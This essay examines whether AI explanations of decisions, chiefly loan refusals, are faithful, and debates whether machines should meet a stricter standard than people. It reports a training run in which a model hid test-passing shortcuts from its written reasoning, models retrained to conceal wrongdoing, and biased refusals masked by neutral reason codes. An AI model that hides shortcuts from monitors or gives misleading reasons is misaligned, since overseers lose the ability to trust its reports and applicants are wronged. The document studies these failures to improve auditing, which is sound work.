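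Training models until their explanations look right is a dangerous way to deal with unfaithful explanations, as an accident that Google disclosed in October 2026 shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) announced the company's safety work on a new model, and an accompanying report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details. Developers often penalise a model in training for taking shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. In one training run, the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

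Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

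Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. But in a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. Google cites these results as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

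A well-meant rule could have the same effect. Suppose a supervisor fines lenders whenever a model's reasoning refers to an applicant's district, and a lender trains its model to avoid the fines. The model can avoid them by ignoring the district or by using it without mentioning it, and the training rewards both equally. Training on customers' ratings of refusal letters would put less pressure on the model, but it would still reward explanations that customers like, whether or not they are true.

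A safer rule would reward explanations that pass a test. If the letter gives missed payments as the reason, the tester removes them from the file and checks whether the decision changes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations this way without needing planted cues, so it can find omissions nobody thought to look for. Interpretability tools did not improve results in its evaluation, which suggests that changing the input and watching the output is still more dependable.

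### Reasons that change with the instructions

The deployer can also alter a model's stated reasons deliberately. Nguyen and colleagues gave three fairly small models 100 moral dilemmas. In one type of dilemma, an assistant in a personnel department learns that favouritism got an unqualified person a job, and must either process the decision silently or leak the evidence to the candidate who lost out. The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on a narrower set of examples, some of which endorsed breaking norms of fairness.

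Before training on the norm-breaking examples, 40% of LLaMA's reasons cited safety rules or professional boundaries, and another 40% cited moral principles. After the training, 85% cited self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. When the trained model was then given a standing instruction in favour of honesty and fairness, all of its reasons cited moral principles. With the opposite instruction, 85% of the original model's reasons cited self-interest. Each percentage comes from only about 20 responses. Pixtral's reasons also shifted towards self-interest after the training, but many were incoherent, while Qwen's mostly continued to cite moral principles.

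The experiment doesn't show that the stated reasons were unfaithful. The retrained LLaMA also concealed wrongdoing that the original model revealed, and its talk of reputation may have described this change in behavior fairly well. That supports Nguyen and colleagues' view that such reasons are useful evidence for an audit. But an auditor can't interpret them without the standing instructions and the training records, which the applicant never sees. Nguyen and colleagues also observe that a clear, consistent justification for a harmful act is harder to contest than a muddled one, and in their experiment the norm-breaking models scored highest for explicit and consistent justification.

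### Accounts of someone else's decision

Sometimes a language model writes the explanation for a decision it didn't make. A lender might, for example, leave decisions to its loan officers and use a model only to draft their explanations. Wang, writing about models' accounts of human decisions, distinguishes three things such a model might achieve. It can predict what a person will choose, which accuracy on new cases is enough to show. It can produce a rationale, which is a coherent and plausible account of the choice. It has explained the decision only if there is evidence that the account tracks what actually produced the choice.

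Wang gives the example of a model that predicts which gambles people accept and attributes their refusals to a particular dislike of losses. Accurate predictions don't show that this explanation is right, because a general dislike of risk could lead to the same refusals. To tell the motives apart, researchers would need gambles on which they lead to different choices. Researchers could also change the reference point, so that the same result counts as a gain for some people and a loss for others.

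Wang also suggests swapping the outcomes, which a lender could easily try. If the lender tells the model that an officer refused a file, the model may write about missed payments. The lender can then tell it that she approved the same file. If the model writes just as convincingly about steady income, its letters are only rationales. A lender that wants an explanation still has to ask the officer, ideally while she is reading the file.

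If the decision came from the invented formula instead, the lender can give the language model the calculation and ask it to put the result into plain words. Anyone can then check the letter against the figures, so its faithfulness no longer depends on the model's insight.

### Using a model's account in a review

A recent audit of mortgage decisions shows how much stated reasons can miss. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small language models two versions of real applications that US lenders had refused. One version had the actual neighbourhood data, and the other had data from a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income. The applicant's finances were identical in both, and neither stated anyone's race. Across 8,373 pairs, three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The largest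 gap was for mostly Hispanic areas of New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the minority-neighbourhood versions and 34.0% of the others.

The models had to pick their reasons from nine standard codes, such as debt relative to income, credit history and collateral, none of which refers to the neighbourhood. When the neighbourhood changed a decision, the applicant would therefore have received financial reasons or "other", the reason that an applicant can do least about. Mistral-7B decided almost equally on the two versions of an application, but when it refused both, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority version in 12 of 15 comparisons. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help, and across the models they widened the gap in the use of "other".

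A reviewer could not discover this from one letter, even a carefully written one. Agarwal and colleagues found it by changing one thing and comparing the results, as in the cue tests. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates this search in hiring, loan and university admission decisions, looking for factors that significantly change a model's decisions even though no more than 30% of the relevant reasoning texts mention them.

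A model's account of its decision is still useful. If it cites two missed payments and the applicant never missed any, the applicant has found an error worth pursuing, whether in the file or the letter. A lender that sends the letter also adopts its reasons, so a court or supervisor can ask whether they are good grounds for refusing anyone. If the reasoning mentions the applicant's accent, the reviewer has a strong reason to investigate whether it affected the decision. Baker and colleagues, whose argument Young reports, think that written reasoning can be highly informative for monitoring even when it doesn't match the underlying computation. The absence of any mention of the accent is much weaker evidence, and a reviewer can't conclude from it that the accent played no part.

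Asking the model months later why it refused the loan is also of little use. It has no memory of the decision beyond the records someone gives it, so it would read the file and compose a new explanation. The lender needs to have saved the original reasoning, the standing instructions, everything the model retrieved and the exact version of the model. A reviewer can then run the case again without the missed payments the letter cited. If the model still refuses the loan, the letter did not give the whole reason.

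## Whether machines and people should meet the same standard

Loan officers can be sincerely wrong about why they refused someone, yet lenders are allowed to rely on their explanations. It can therefore seem unfair to forbid lenders from using a model whose explanations are no worse. A law that did so would apply a double standard by demanding more explanation from machines than from people who make the same decision.

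Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued against such double standards. Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, disagrees with them, and reduces their case to two premises:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

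The conclusion, that the concern is mistaken, follows from these premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### The case for a single standard

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they disagree with others about what form it should take. One report they criticize was published in 2018 by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee thought it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could produce a full explanation of its decisions, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. It also wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if those systems were less accurate.

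Judges are not held to the standard of explanation proposed for AI decisions. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. A judge may also decide which outcome is fair and then look for precedents to support it, in which case the written reasons conceal the real ones.

Zerilli and colleagues think decisions should be explained at the level of practical reasoning, the kind people use to justify actions. Someone who explains why she bought a house, or an official who explains why he refused parole, mentions the few considerations that mattered most. Software now makes or supports the same kinds of decisions, so they think its decisions should be explained at the same level, and that a list of weighted factors can be enough.

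In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) also give less importance to a system's inner workings. They think fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend more on understanding why the decision is correct. But a lender that only has to show that a refusal was correct can look for a good reason afterwards, whatever the system relied on.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that how strictly a decider is checked should depend on the stakes, not on whether the decider is a person or a machine. They describe two kinds of audit. A performance-based audit checks whether the decider does the job properly, through independent reviews, annual reports, published reasons, and continuing training for people or updates for software. An accreditation-based audit checks only credentials, such as a professional's degree or a certificate that software must have before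 an agency buys it. Parole decisions and medical screening call for both, while accreditation may be enough for a program that recommends films. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) similarly ties the right to an explanation to a decision's long-term effect on someone's life, rather than to the use of an algorithm.

Zerilli and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that a single algorithm can decide about millions of people, while most officials decide about far fewer. They reply that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that wider reach means higher stakes, which call for a stricter standard whoever decides. This is a good reply, but they concede a lot in making it. If a lender replaces 200 loan officers with one model, a fault in the model can affect every applicant, so by their rule the model should face a stricter standard than any one officer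 did. The fairer comparison is with the lender's credit policy, which also governs every case.

A person who decides badly risks dismissal, a fine or prison, and software doesn't. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need such penalties because their motives can lead them astray. Software has no such motives, they argue, so penalties only bring people up to its level. This answer overlooks the motives of the organisation that uses the software. A lender may want cheap decisions and explanations that are hard to contest, and demanding an explanation is partly a way to keep the lender honest. But the lender has much the same motives when it employs loan officers, so those motives are a reason to be strict with lenders rather than with machines.

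The last objection is that committees and juries make people defend their views to one another. Zerilli and colleagues reply that groups make sure people offer justifications, but not that the justifications are good. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if she added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. They admit that a photocopier queue differs from a public committee. They argue more convincingly that the comparison is uneven, since a lone official's decision would also be less transparent than a committee's.

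They do allow an exception. If AI becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, they think a double standard would probably be justified, because apart from efficiency there is little reason to adopt software that decides no better than people. They didn't extend this exception to explanation, because they knew of nobody who had argued that software could be more transparent than people. But some software plainly is more transparent, including the formula used by the invented lender.

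### Reasons as commitments

The premise that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people relies on evidence that people often invent their reasons. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts this evidence but argues that giving a reason commits a person to acting on it, and that others will criticise her if she doesn't. A loan officer who tells an applicant he was refused because of two missed payments will find it awkward to approve another applicant who has missed three and whose file is otherwise identical. She may start to refuse people for the reason she gave, even if it wasn't her reason the first time. Philosophers call this effect "mindshaping".

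Peters finds support in later experiments on choice blindness, in which researchers trick people into defending a choice they didn't make. In one experiment, when participants saw the same pairs of faces again, they kept choosing the face they had defended over the one they had first picked. In another, Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had just rated a political statement. Many defended the opposite view, and the change in their views was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

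Separate explanation software, such as LIME, has no such effect on the model it explains. Peters imagines a black box that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and an explanation program that attributes its predictions to age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explanation will often predict the output correctly, but it will stay wrong until a programmer notices, because it doesn't change how the black box works. An official who cited age would be under some pressure to actually decide by age. Developers could force the black box to follow its simplified explanation, but Peters thinks it would then lose the accuracy that justified using it.

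Peters makes a similar point about intuition. A doctor may have learned good reasons for a judgement that she now makes automatically and can no longer explain. A neural network's patterns come from data and may never have had such reasons behind them. He concedes that people also absorb prejudices in this way.

He concludes only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of AI systems, and he knew of no study that had compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. Instead, he points out that people seldom accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons. This is weak evidence, because few people see enough of an officer's decisions to notice. Giving a reason also commits an officer only in later decisions, so the reason in a refusal letter may come to explain later refusals even if it did not explain that one. And an officer who dislikes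 an applicant's accent can keep to his stated reason, such as missed payments, while searching harder for them in that applicant's file than in others.

A defender of Zerilli and colleagues can add that a lender's staff could test the explanations against the model and correct whichever is wrong. Peters's comparison leaves out such combinations of people and software, although an applicant always deals with one. If the model is readable, the explanation can be the rule that produced the decision, so there is no discrepancy to correct.

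### Whether language models keep to their reasons

Peters wrote about systems in which one program decides and another explains. A language model can do both, and giving a reason may affect its choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested models on risky choices. It found that asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices closer to those of an ideally rational agent, although more than half of the reasoning models hardly changed.

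Peters's argument, though, requires the reason to influence later decisions. A language model normally decides the next loan application without access to the earlier letter, unless someone shows it the letter. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that even within one conversation, the explanation comes from a further computation that starts from the answer already given, and nothing guarantees that this computation draws on what produced the answer.

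*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined how six leading models misjudged writers' ages and how they explained themselves after learning the truth. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, but in independent sessions with blind presentation it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. The paper calls this "confession without correction". Since a confession in one session couldn't influence another, the result doesn't show what a model would do if it could remember its confessions.

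Developers can try to train models to be more consistent. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when its description of its behaviour, such as which requests it refuses, matches what it does in other conversations. In principle, the model could do this by changing either the description or the behaviour, but only a change in behaviour would resemble an officer keeping her word.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes how a model's behaviour can influence its explanations. Researchers trained models on explanations of their original behaviour. As the models' behaviour drifted, their explanations came to match the new behaviour better than the old. This is good for faithfulness, but it doesn't commit the models to behaving consistently. An officer who updated her stated reasons whenever her habits changed would be honest, but applicants still couldn't rely on her to treat the next case like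 the last.

Peters worries that people will trust a machine's reasons because they assume, as they would with a person, that whoever gives a reason will stick to it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives this worry some support. Explanations that stated a criterion the model also applied helped people predict its next answers, but persuasive explanations without such a criterion could distract people. Peters would tell people subject to a machine's decisions that its reasons come without the usual commitment, though he recognises that this might lead them to reject accurate systems.

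### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

Hill is willing to grant that AI is as transparent as people, but he argues that this does not make the demand for more transparency mistaken, because what stays hidden may be more dangerous in a machine. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly, work in much the same way in everyone, and are relatively safe, but AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals.

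His most extreme example comes from people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. An AI system might carry out its instructions in a strange way that turns the universe into paper clips. No human decision-maker would choose that, however little we know about how human minds work. If the system could give plausible reasons for its decisions, as people do, those reasons would only hide the danger.

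Hill expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas AI may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. A supervisor knows that some officers dislike certain accents and can watch for it. But a model might mark people down for an odd combination of shopping habits that is common in one ethnic group, and the supervisor might never think to check for that.

Hill's standard depends on how stable and predictable a decision-maker is, not on whether it is human. He thinks there might be no relevant difference between people and AI if there were only one kind of AI, and people had watched it develop slowly and behave predictably for a long time. He also wouldn't entrust decisions to new kinds of humans if they appeared as quickly and unpredictably as AI systems do. He concludes that AI should meet a higher standard, but his reasoning supports setting the standard for each system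 according to its stability. A scorecard that has worked the same way for 20 years is more stable than many loan officers, and should face lighter demands than a new language model.

Zerilli and colleagues could accept much of this by counting an unfamiliar risk as part of the stakes. They could also question how safe human opacity is, since racism has done enormous harm even when it was predictable. They argue that human prejudice is harder to correct than most machine bias because it is tied to emotion and resists evidence. Developers, by contrast, can often fix unrepresentative data by adding data on the missing groups. They admit that this doesn't help when the data accurately record past discrimination.

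Better explanations also may not be the right response to unfamiliar mistakes. In their mortgage audit, Agarwal and colleagues found bias by comparing decisions, not by reading the stated reasons. Hill's argument is therefore a stronger reason to test AI systems more thoroughly than to send applicants longer explanations.

The premise Hill attacks is also weak because it assumes the human standard is good enough. If people explain their decisions badly, we could treat people and machines equally by asking more of people. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) notes that rules requiring people to document their decisions are the exception. It says the law might reasonably demand more of people in some situations and more of AI in others.

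### What designers can see and change

The critics who raised the Boeing 737 MAX crash, where one faulty sensor misled an automatic system, defend a double standard more directly. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they hold that important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. Engineers can usually learn more about how a program works than neuroscientists can about how an officer's brain produces her beliefs. The principle therefore requires more transparency from the program than from the officer, at least for design-level explanations.

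These critics also argue that people are more responsible for an algorithm's decisions than for a colleague's, because they choose how to build the algorithm and can change it later, but can't rewire a colleague's brain. On this view, they should therefore be able to explain how the algorithm works. The critics treat this as a default that other considerations can override, for example if requiring an explanation would keep a powerful but opaque system out of a field where it could bring a breakthrough.

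They also mention privacy but don't develop the point. A lender can record every step its model takes, but it would be wrong to read a loan officer's private messages to find out what he thinks of applicants' accents. Privacy is therefore a reason to accept less transparency from people, even where more is feasible.

One reply is that people can see a model's design without understanding it, especially if the model is very large. Lenders also shape their officers' decisions through hiring, credit policy and bonuses, and they are responsible for those choices too. But a lender has much more control over which model it buys than over what its officers think. If a readable model would work equally well, the lender has little excuse for choosing an opaque one.

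The argument supports a limited double standard. Engineers and supervisors can use records of a model's design and tests, so a lender should keep more of these records for a model than it could for a loan officer. Most applicants can't use them, and the argument doesn't show that a letter about a model's decision should include more detail than a letter about an officer's. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) observes that a hiring committee tells a candidate that her references were unconvincing, not what happened in its members' brains. The paper bases the demand for transparency on the autonomy of the person affected by the decision. Human deciders can threaten that autonomy too, so this demand doesn't require a double standard.

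### Why judges seem easier to understand

Zerilli and colleagues suspected that people expect more of machines because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (*The Human Black-Box*, 2022) tested this in three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online. Participants read about a judge assessing the risk that a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter reviewing video interviews, or a radiologist examining scans, or about an algorithm doing the same job. Some immediately rated their understanding of the decision process on a scale from 1 to 7. Others first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to show people how little they know.

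| Decider | Average rating given at once | Average rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm for reoffending | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm for interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm for scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain the process reduced the gap between the judge and the algorithm from 1.39 points to 0.19. In all three experiments, ratings fell further for the person than for the algorithm. The effect was small (partial eta squared of 0.02 to 0.03).

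Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that a judge does it the same way. To test this with another 400 participants, they told some that ordinary people find it easy to judge the risk of reoffending, and told the rest that people find it very difficult. In the first group, trying to explain lowered ratings by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. In the second group, ratings fell by 0.48 points for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a further experiment with 400 people, the illusion about radiologists shrank when participants first described how they differed from a radiologist.

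The participants knew nothing specific about how either decider worked, so the results may not hold for someone who has received an explanation. The ratings also measure people's sense of understanding rather than their actual understanding. People may sometimes understand a judge correctly by imagining themselves in the judge's place, because judges are people too. In Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, outsiders correctly guessed what makes a job applicant seem intelligent.

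Bonezzi and colleagues ask whether society holds algorithms to an unreasonably high standard. Their experiments can't settle the question, because a demand may be justified even if people make it for a bad reason. A patient might want a second opinion only because she disliked the doctor's manner, but the diagnosis might still need checking. The experiments weaken one argument for a double standard, that people are easier to understand than algorithms. They don't affect arguments based on unfamiliar mistakes, control over design or privacy, which don't depend on that belief. And if people overestimate how well they understand judges, they may be asking too little of judges rather than too much of algorithms.

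### Explanation or accuracy

Surveys show that people want AI to be explainable, but many would give up some explanation for accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons rated the importance of explainability across many uses of AI at about 3.7 out of 5 on average, roughly 0.55 standard deviations above the midpoint. In a study of 84 people, participants rated explainability as more important when the stakes were high (by 0.33 standard deviations) and when the AI was allocating something scarce (by 0.19).

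The researchers then asked 1,344 Americans to choose a point on a scale from an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, people leaned towards accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They leaned only 0.06 standard deviations further when the stakes were high. The scale may have encouraged people to favour accuracy, since an AI that is never accurate is useless however explainable it is. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more appealing.

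In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) offered more realistic options. They asked 468 people to choose one of three systems for an organisation to use. The first was 75% accurate and fully transparent, the second 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third 95% accurate and not transparent. The odds of preferring a more accurate system were about 1.9 times as high for medical diagnosis as for credit scoring or hiring, and 1.7 times as high as for criminal justice. But the type of use and the wording of the task together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices.

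All four uses involve high stakes, so stakes alone can't account for the difference. It may arise because a refused borrower can use an explanation to object or apply again, while a patient mostly needs the right diagnosis. However, the participants chose on behalf of the organisation, and people the system had refused might choose differently.

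## Whether people are owed an explanation, and why

Many people want AI decisions explained, but that doesn't show that lenders have a duty to explain them. Philosophers who believe in such a duty disagree about its basis, which determines what an explanation must contain. An explanation meant to help a refused loan applicant defend her interests has to give her something she can use, while one meant to let citizens keep watch over powerful institutions could go to a regulator without mentioning her.

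### Speaking up for oneself

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with examples of people who had no way to defend themselves. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. Washington, D.C., fired teachers on the basis of a complex, proprietary model of their performance, and the teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why.

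What they lacked was the ability that Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. It includes having some influence on an institution's rules, planning one's life around those rules, and getting mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. The argument for a right to explanation has four premises:

1. People have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy when an institution has serious power over them that they can't reasonably avoid.
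2. Opaque rules and opaque software threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
4. Explanations cost little enough that nobody could reasonably reject a duty to provide them.

The first premise can cover private lenders as well as the state. Vredenburgh counts an institution as non-voluntary if it distributes something too valuable to do without, and a person can avoid a particular bank more easily than the need for credit. The argument also applies to human bureaucracies, since decisions made by clerks can be as opaque as those made by computers.

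The third premise needs more defence, because evidence of wrongdoing might seem to be enough without an explanation. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Nobody explained the rejections, but his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position would not have known they had anything to complain about. Similarly, someone rejected over her credit score can't object that it is a poor sign of trustworthiness unless she knows the employer treats it as one.

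On this account, the invented lender owes applicants its rules and the main reasons for them. It should tell them that it counts income, missed payments and credit use, and why it thinks each is relevant to repayment. To help them plan, it should add what generally enables people to repay loans. It doesn't usually have to reveal anyone's motivating reasons or reconstruct how it reached a particular decision. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian system that billed welfare recipients for debts calculated as if they earned their yearly income in equal instalments. Once campaigners publicised the method, people with seasonal work could show that their debts were wrong without being told how their own cases were decided.

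General rules are enough there because the rule itself was faulty. But if another bank has wrongly reported two missed payments, the applicant also needs to see the figures the lender used.

The fourth premise faces a dilemma. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, while a detailed one may be useless to anyone but an expert, and tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. To solve this, Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a general description of the rules and giving people free expert help in using it. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

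Cordasco and Véliz (2026) doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right to an explanation. They argue that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and can be independently checked. In some decisions, the decider can't fix the criteria in advance and has to discover them along the way. Requiring such explanations would make those decisions worse. They think people are sometimes owed detailed explanations anyway, for the sake of legality, fairness or trust. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, had already based the right on trust. Cordasco and Véliz's objection probably applies more to a publisher choosing between manuscripts than to a lender, which knows from the start that it wants borrowers who will repay.

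### Answering to the public

*Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar 2022) starts from power instead. You have power over people if you can shape their prospects, options and beliefs and they can't do the same to you. AI can concentrate such power. For example, the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

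Power of this kind must normally serve good ends, follow proper procedures, and belong to people with a right to exercise it, which for Lazar usually means that those subject to it have authorised them. But people can't hold the powerful to these conditions unless they can tell whether the powerful are meeting them. Lazar argues that even a state that always ruled well would not be legitimate if its citizens could never find out whether it was respecting its limits. Officials and companies that use software to help make decisions therefore have to explain the software too.

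Lazar argues that those with power over others owe this explanation to the whole political community. The lender would still owe it if a refused applicant didn't care about the reason, or if a letter satisfied her. The explanation has to let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether the lender stays within its authority and treats like cases alike, which would presumably take figures on many decisions as well as the rules. The argument fits a government agency or a dominant credit bureau better than a small lender with many competitors, which has little power in Lazar's sense. Lazar also makes exceptions for choices that are entirely one's own, such as whom to give a present to, and accepts that a sufficiently important goal can override the requirement.

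Binns (2018) bases the duty to explain on public reason, the idea that institutions should justify their rules by principles that citizens share. As Huang and Grote describe this view, a justification fails if it depends on controversial claims that citizens could reasonably reject. This is a higher standard than Vredenburgh's, which requires only the rule and some information about why it is appropriate. Suppose a public lender gave lower scores to unmarried couples because its directors thought living together was sinful. The lender could state the rule and the reason truthfully and still fail Binns's test.

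In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk also wants governments to justify whole systems, including how they distribute benefits and burdens, by standards the public has set politically. Personal advice about how to get a better result can increase the state's power over people. Pamuk imagines child-protection software telling parents to move house or get mental health treatment if they want to keep their child. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and no way to question whether the advice made sense. Vredenburgh's account partly avoids this problem because it requires general facts about what leads to good outcomes, which parents and their advisers could dispute.

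### What a decider owes this applicant

*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about. These duties concern both what decision-makers know and what they do. Automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate these duties, and it argues that this is a weighty reason against using opaque ones. The lender therefore seems to need to understand its model before it writes any letter. If nobody there can tell whether the model treats missed payments sensibly, the lender may have failed to consider the applicant properly, even if she never asks why it refused her.

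Dishaw (2025) holds that justifying an algorithmic decision means conveying the reasons for that particular decision. Huang and Grote, who report this view, use "justification" more broadly to mean defending a model's use across everyone it affects. The difference matters when a good policy produces a bad decision. Suppose the lender proves that its formula predicts well and treats different groups fairly. An applicant who missed two payments while in hospital could accept all that and still ask what justifies refusing him. Dishaw would not accept an account of the policy as an answer, but the lender may have nothing else to offer, because the formula left out the hospital stay and no employee considered it. To meet Dishaw's standard, someone would have to review his case rather than write a better explanation of the original decision.

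### Whether the right asks for too much

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that lenders can supply the explanations people need. An explanation should at least identify something that made a difference to the outcome, and in a complex model nobody may be able to do this reliably. Even a correct explanation may not be detailed enough. Suppose a bank tells a mortgage applicant that her short loan history made the difference. The bank might count loan history because it shows how responsibly people use credit, or merely because it tends to go with wealth. To judge whether the refusal was fair, she needs to know the reason, and Taylor thinks software doesn't have reasons.

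The bank can still explain why its staff chose loan history as an input, or chose a model that selects its own inputs. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect its owner's reasons but observes that companies often hide them. A law can require a company to disclose its reasons, though it can't make a neural network easier to understand. So the objection is a limited problem for Vredenburgh, who asks for the reasons behind rules, and a more serious one for Dishaw, because the bank might be able to defend its choice of model without knowing why the model refused this applicant.

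Taylor suggests judging automated systems by their outcomes, such as whether they favour the rich or produce racist results. The mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues shows that this can reveal a lot. But an applicant can't learn from statistics about thousands of people that her file contains somebody else's missed payments, and Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

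The duty might also be too heavy. Taylor points out that it would expose institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases no such right exists. They argue that a right to explanations of individual decisions, justifications based on public reason, or explanations of whole systems would be superfluous, impossible to fulfil, or worse than some other way of securing what matters. They also see no good reason to demand more justification here than in similar areas of science policy. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

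Vredenburgh can answer that ordinary institutions already give reasons in many settings. British employers, for example, must give them to dismissed employees who ask. The point about rarity also has a weakness, which is that an applicant can't know whether hers is one of the rare cases until she gets the explanation. A duty to explain only the unjustified refusals would be useless, so the lender has to explain many sound decisions to expose a few bad ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work the explanations take. The invented lender already has the calculation, so it would have almost no extra work. Karlan and Kugelberg have a stronger case when the lender uses a model with a billion parameters.

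Grote and Paulo (2025) object that most people couldn't use the explanations. Their argument, as Huang and Grote recount it, is that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes both statistical skill and knowledge of the field, which lenders and agencies can't expect laypeople to have. They prefer an approach modeled on medicine, in which independent institutions establish that a system is safe, much as patients rely on regulators to assess drugs.

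Grote's later paper with Huang partly answers this. A patient with an unexplained headache may not know which of her habits are relevant, but a good doctor knows what to ask. Huang and Grote propose that caseworkers, whom Vredenburgh had already recommended, could do the same for people who want to challenge a decision. They admit this would be expensive, and that better-off people might find it easier to exploit what they learn about a model. Still, certifying a credit model won't correct one applicant's record, just as approving a drug doesn't help a patient whose pharmacist hands over the wrong bottle. The medical model therefore seems useful as a supplement to individual explanations, but a poor replacement for them.

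### Whether accuracy is enough

Medicine offers the strongest case for doing without explanations. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that doctors often rely on treatments that good evidence supports, even though nobody fully understands why they work. If a hospital rejects a more accurate diagnostic program because it is opaque, it will miss some patients' diseases and give other patients needless tests. London concludes that accuracy should come first where people know little about the underlying causes.

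Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, accepts London's focus on accuracy but applies it to the final decision, which a person usually makes after seeing the program's output. In one experiment, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without the system, because they mostly kept their own answer when the system disagreed. People can also trust a system too much. When 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

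These studies show that a more accurate system doesn't guarantee better decisions. The evidence that explanations would help is weaker. Buijsman acknowledges that standard methods, such as lists of important features, have helped little or not at all. Explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check have done better in a few studies. The argument is also weaker if the model decides alone, because then no one can misuse its advice. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results, outcomes give no reason to reject it, though autonomy and legitimacy may.

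Lenders and hospitals may not always have to choose between accuracy and explainability. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between the two, and suggests using opaque AI only in supporting roles, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the AI.

Muralidharan and Savulescu think systems should give justifying reasons instead of revealing how they work. They imagine a cancer patient for whom a program recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnic group. Knowing that his ethnic group was a factor tells him little. He would learn more from a second program whose stated reason was that chemotherapy would ruin his enjoyment of food, which is central to his life and culture. Their view seems right for advice, because the patient can check the reason against his own values and reject the recommendation.

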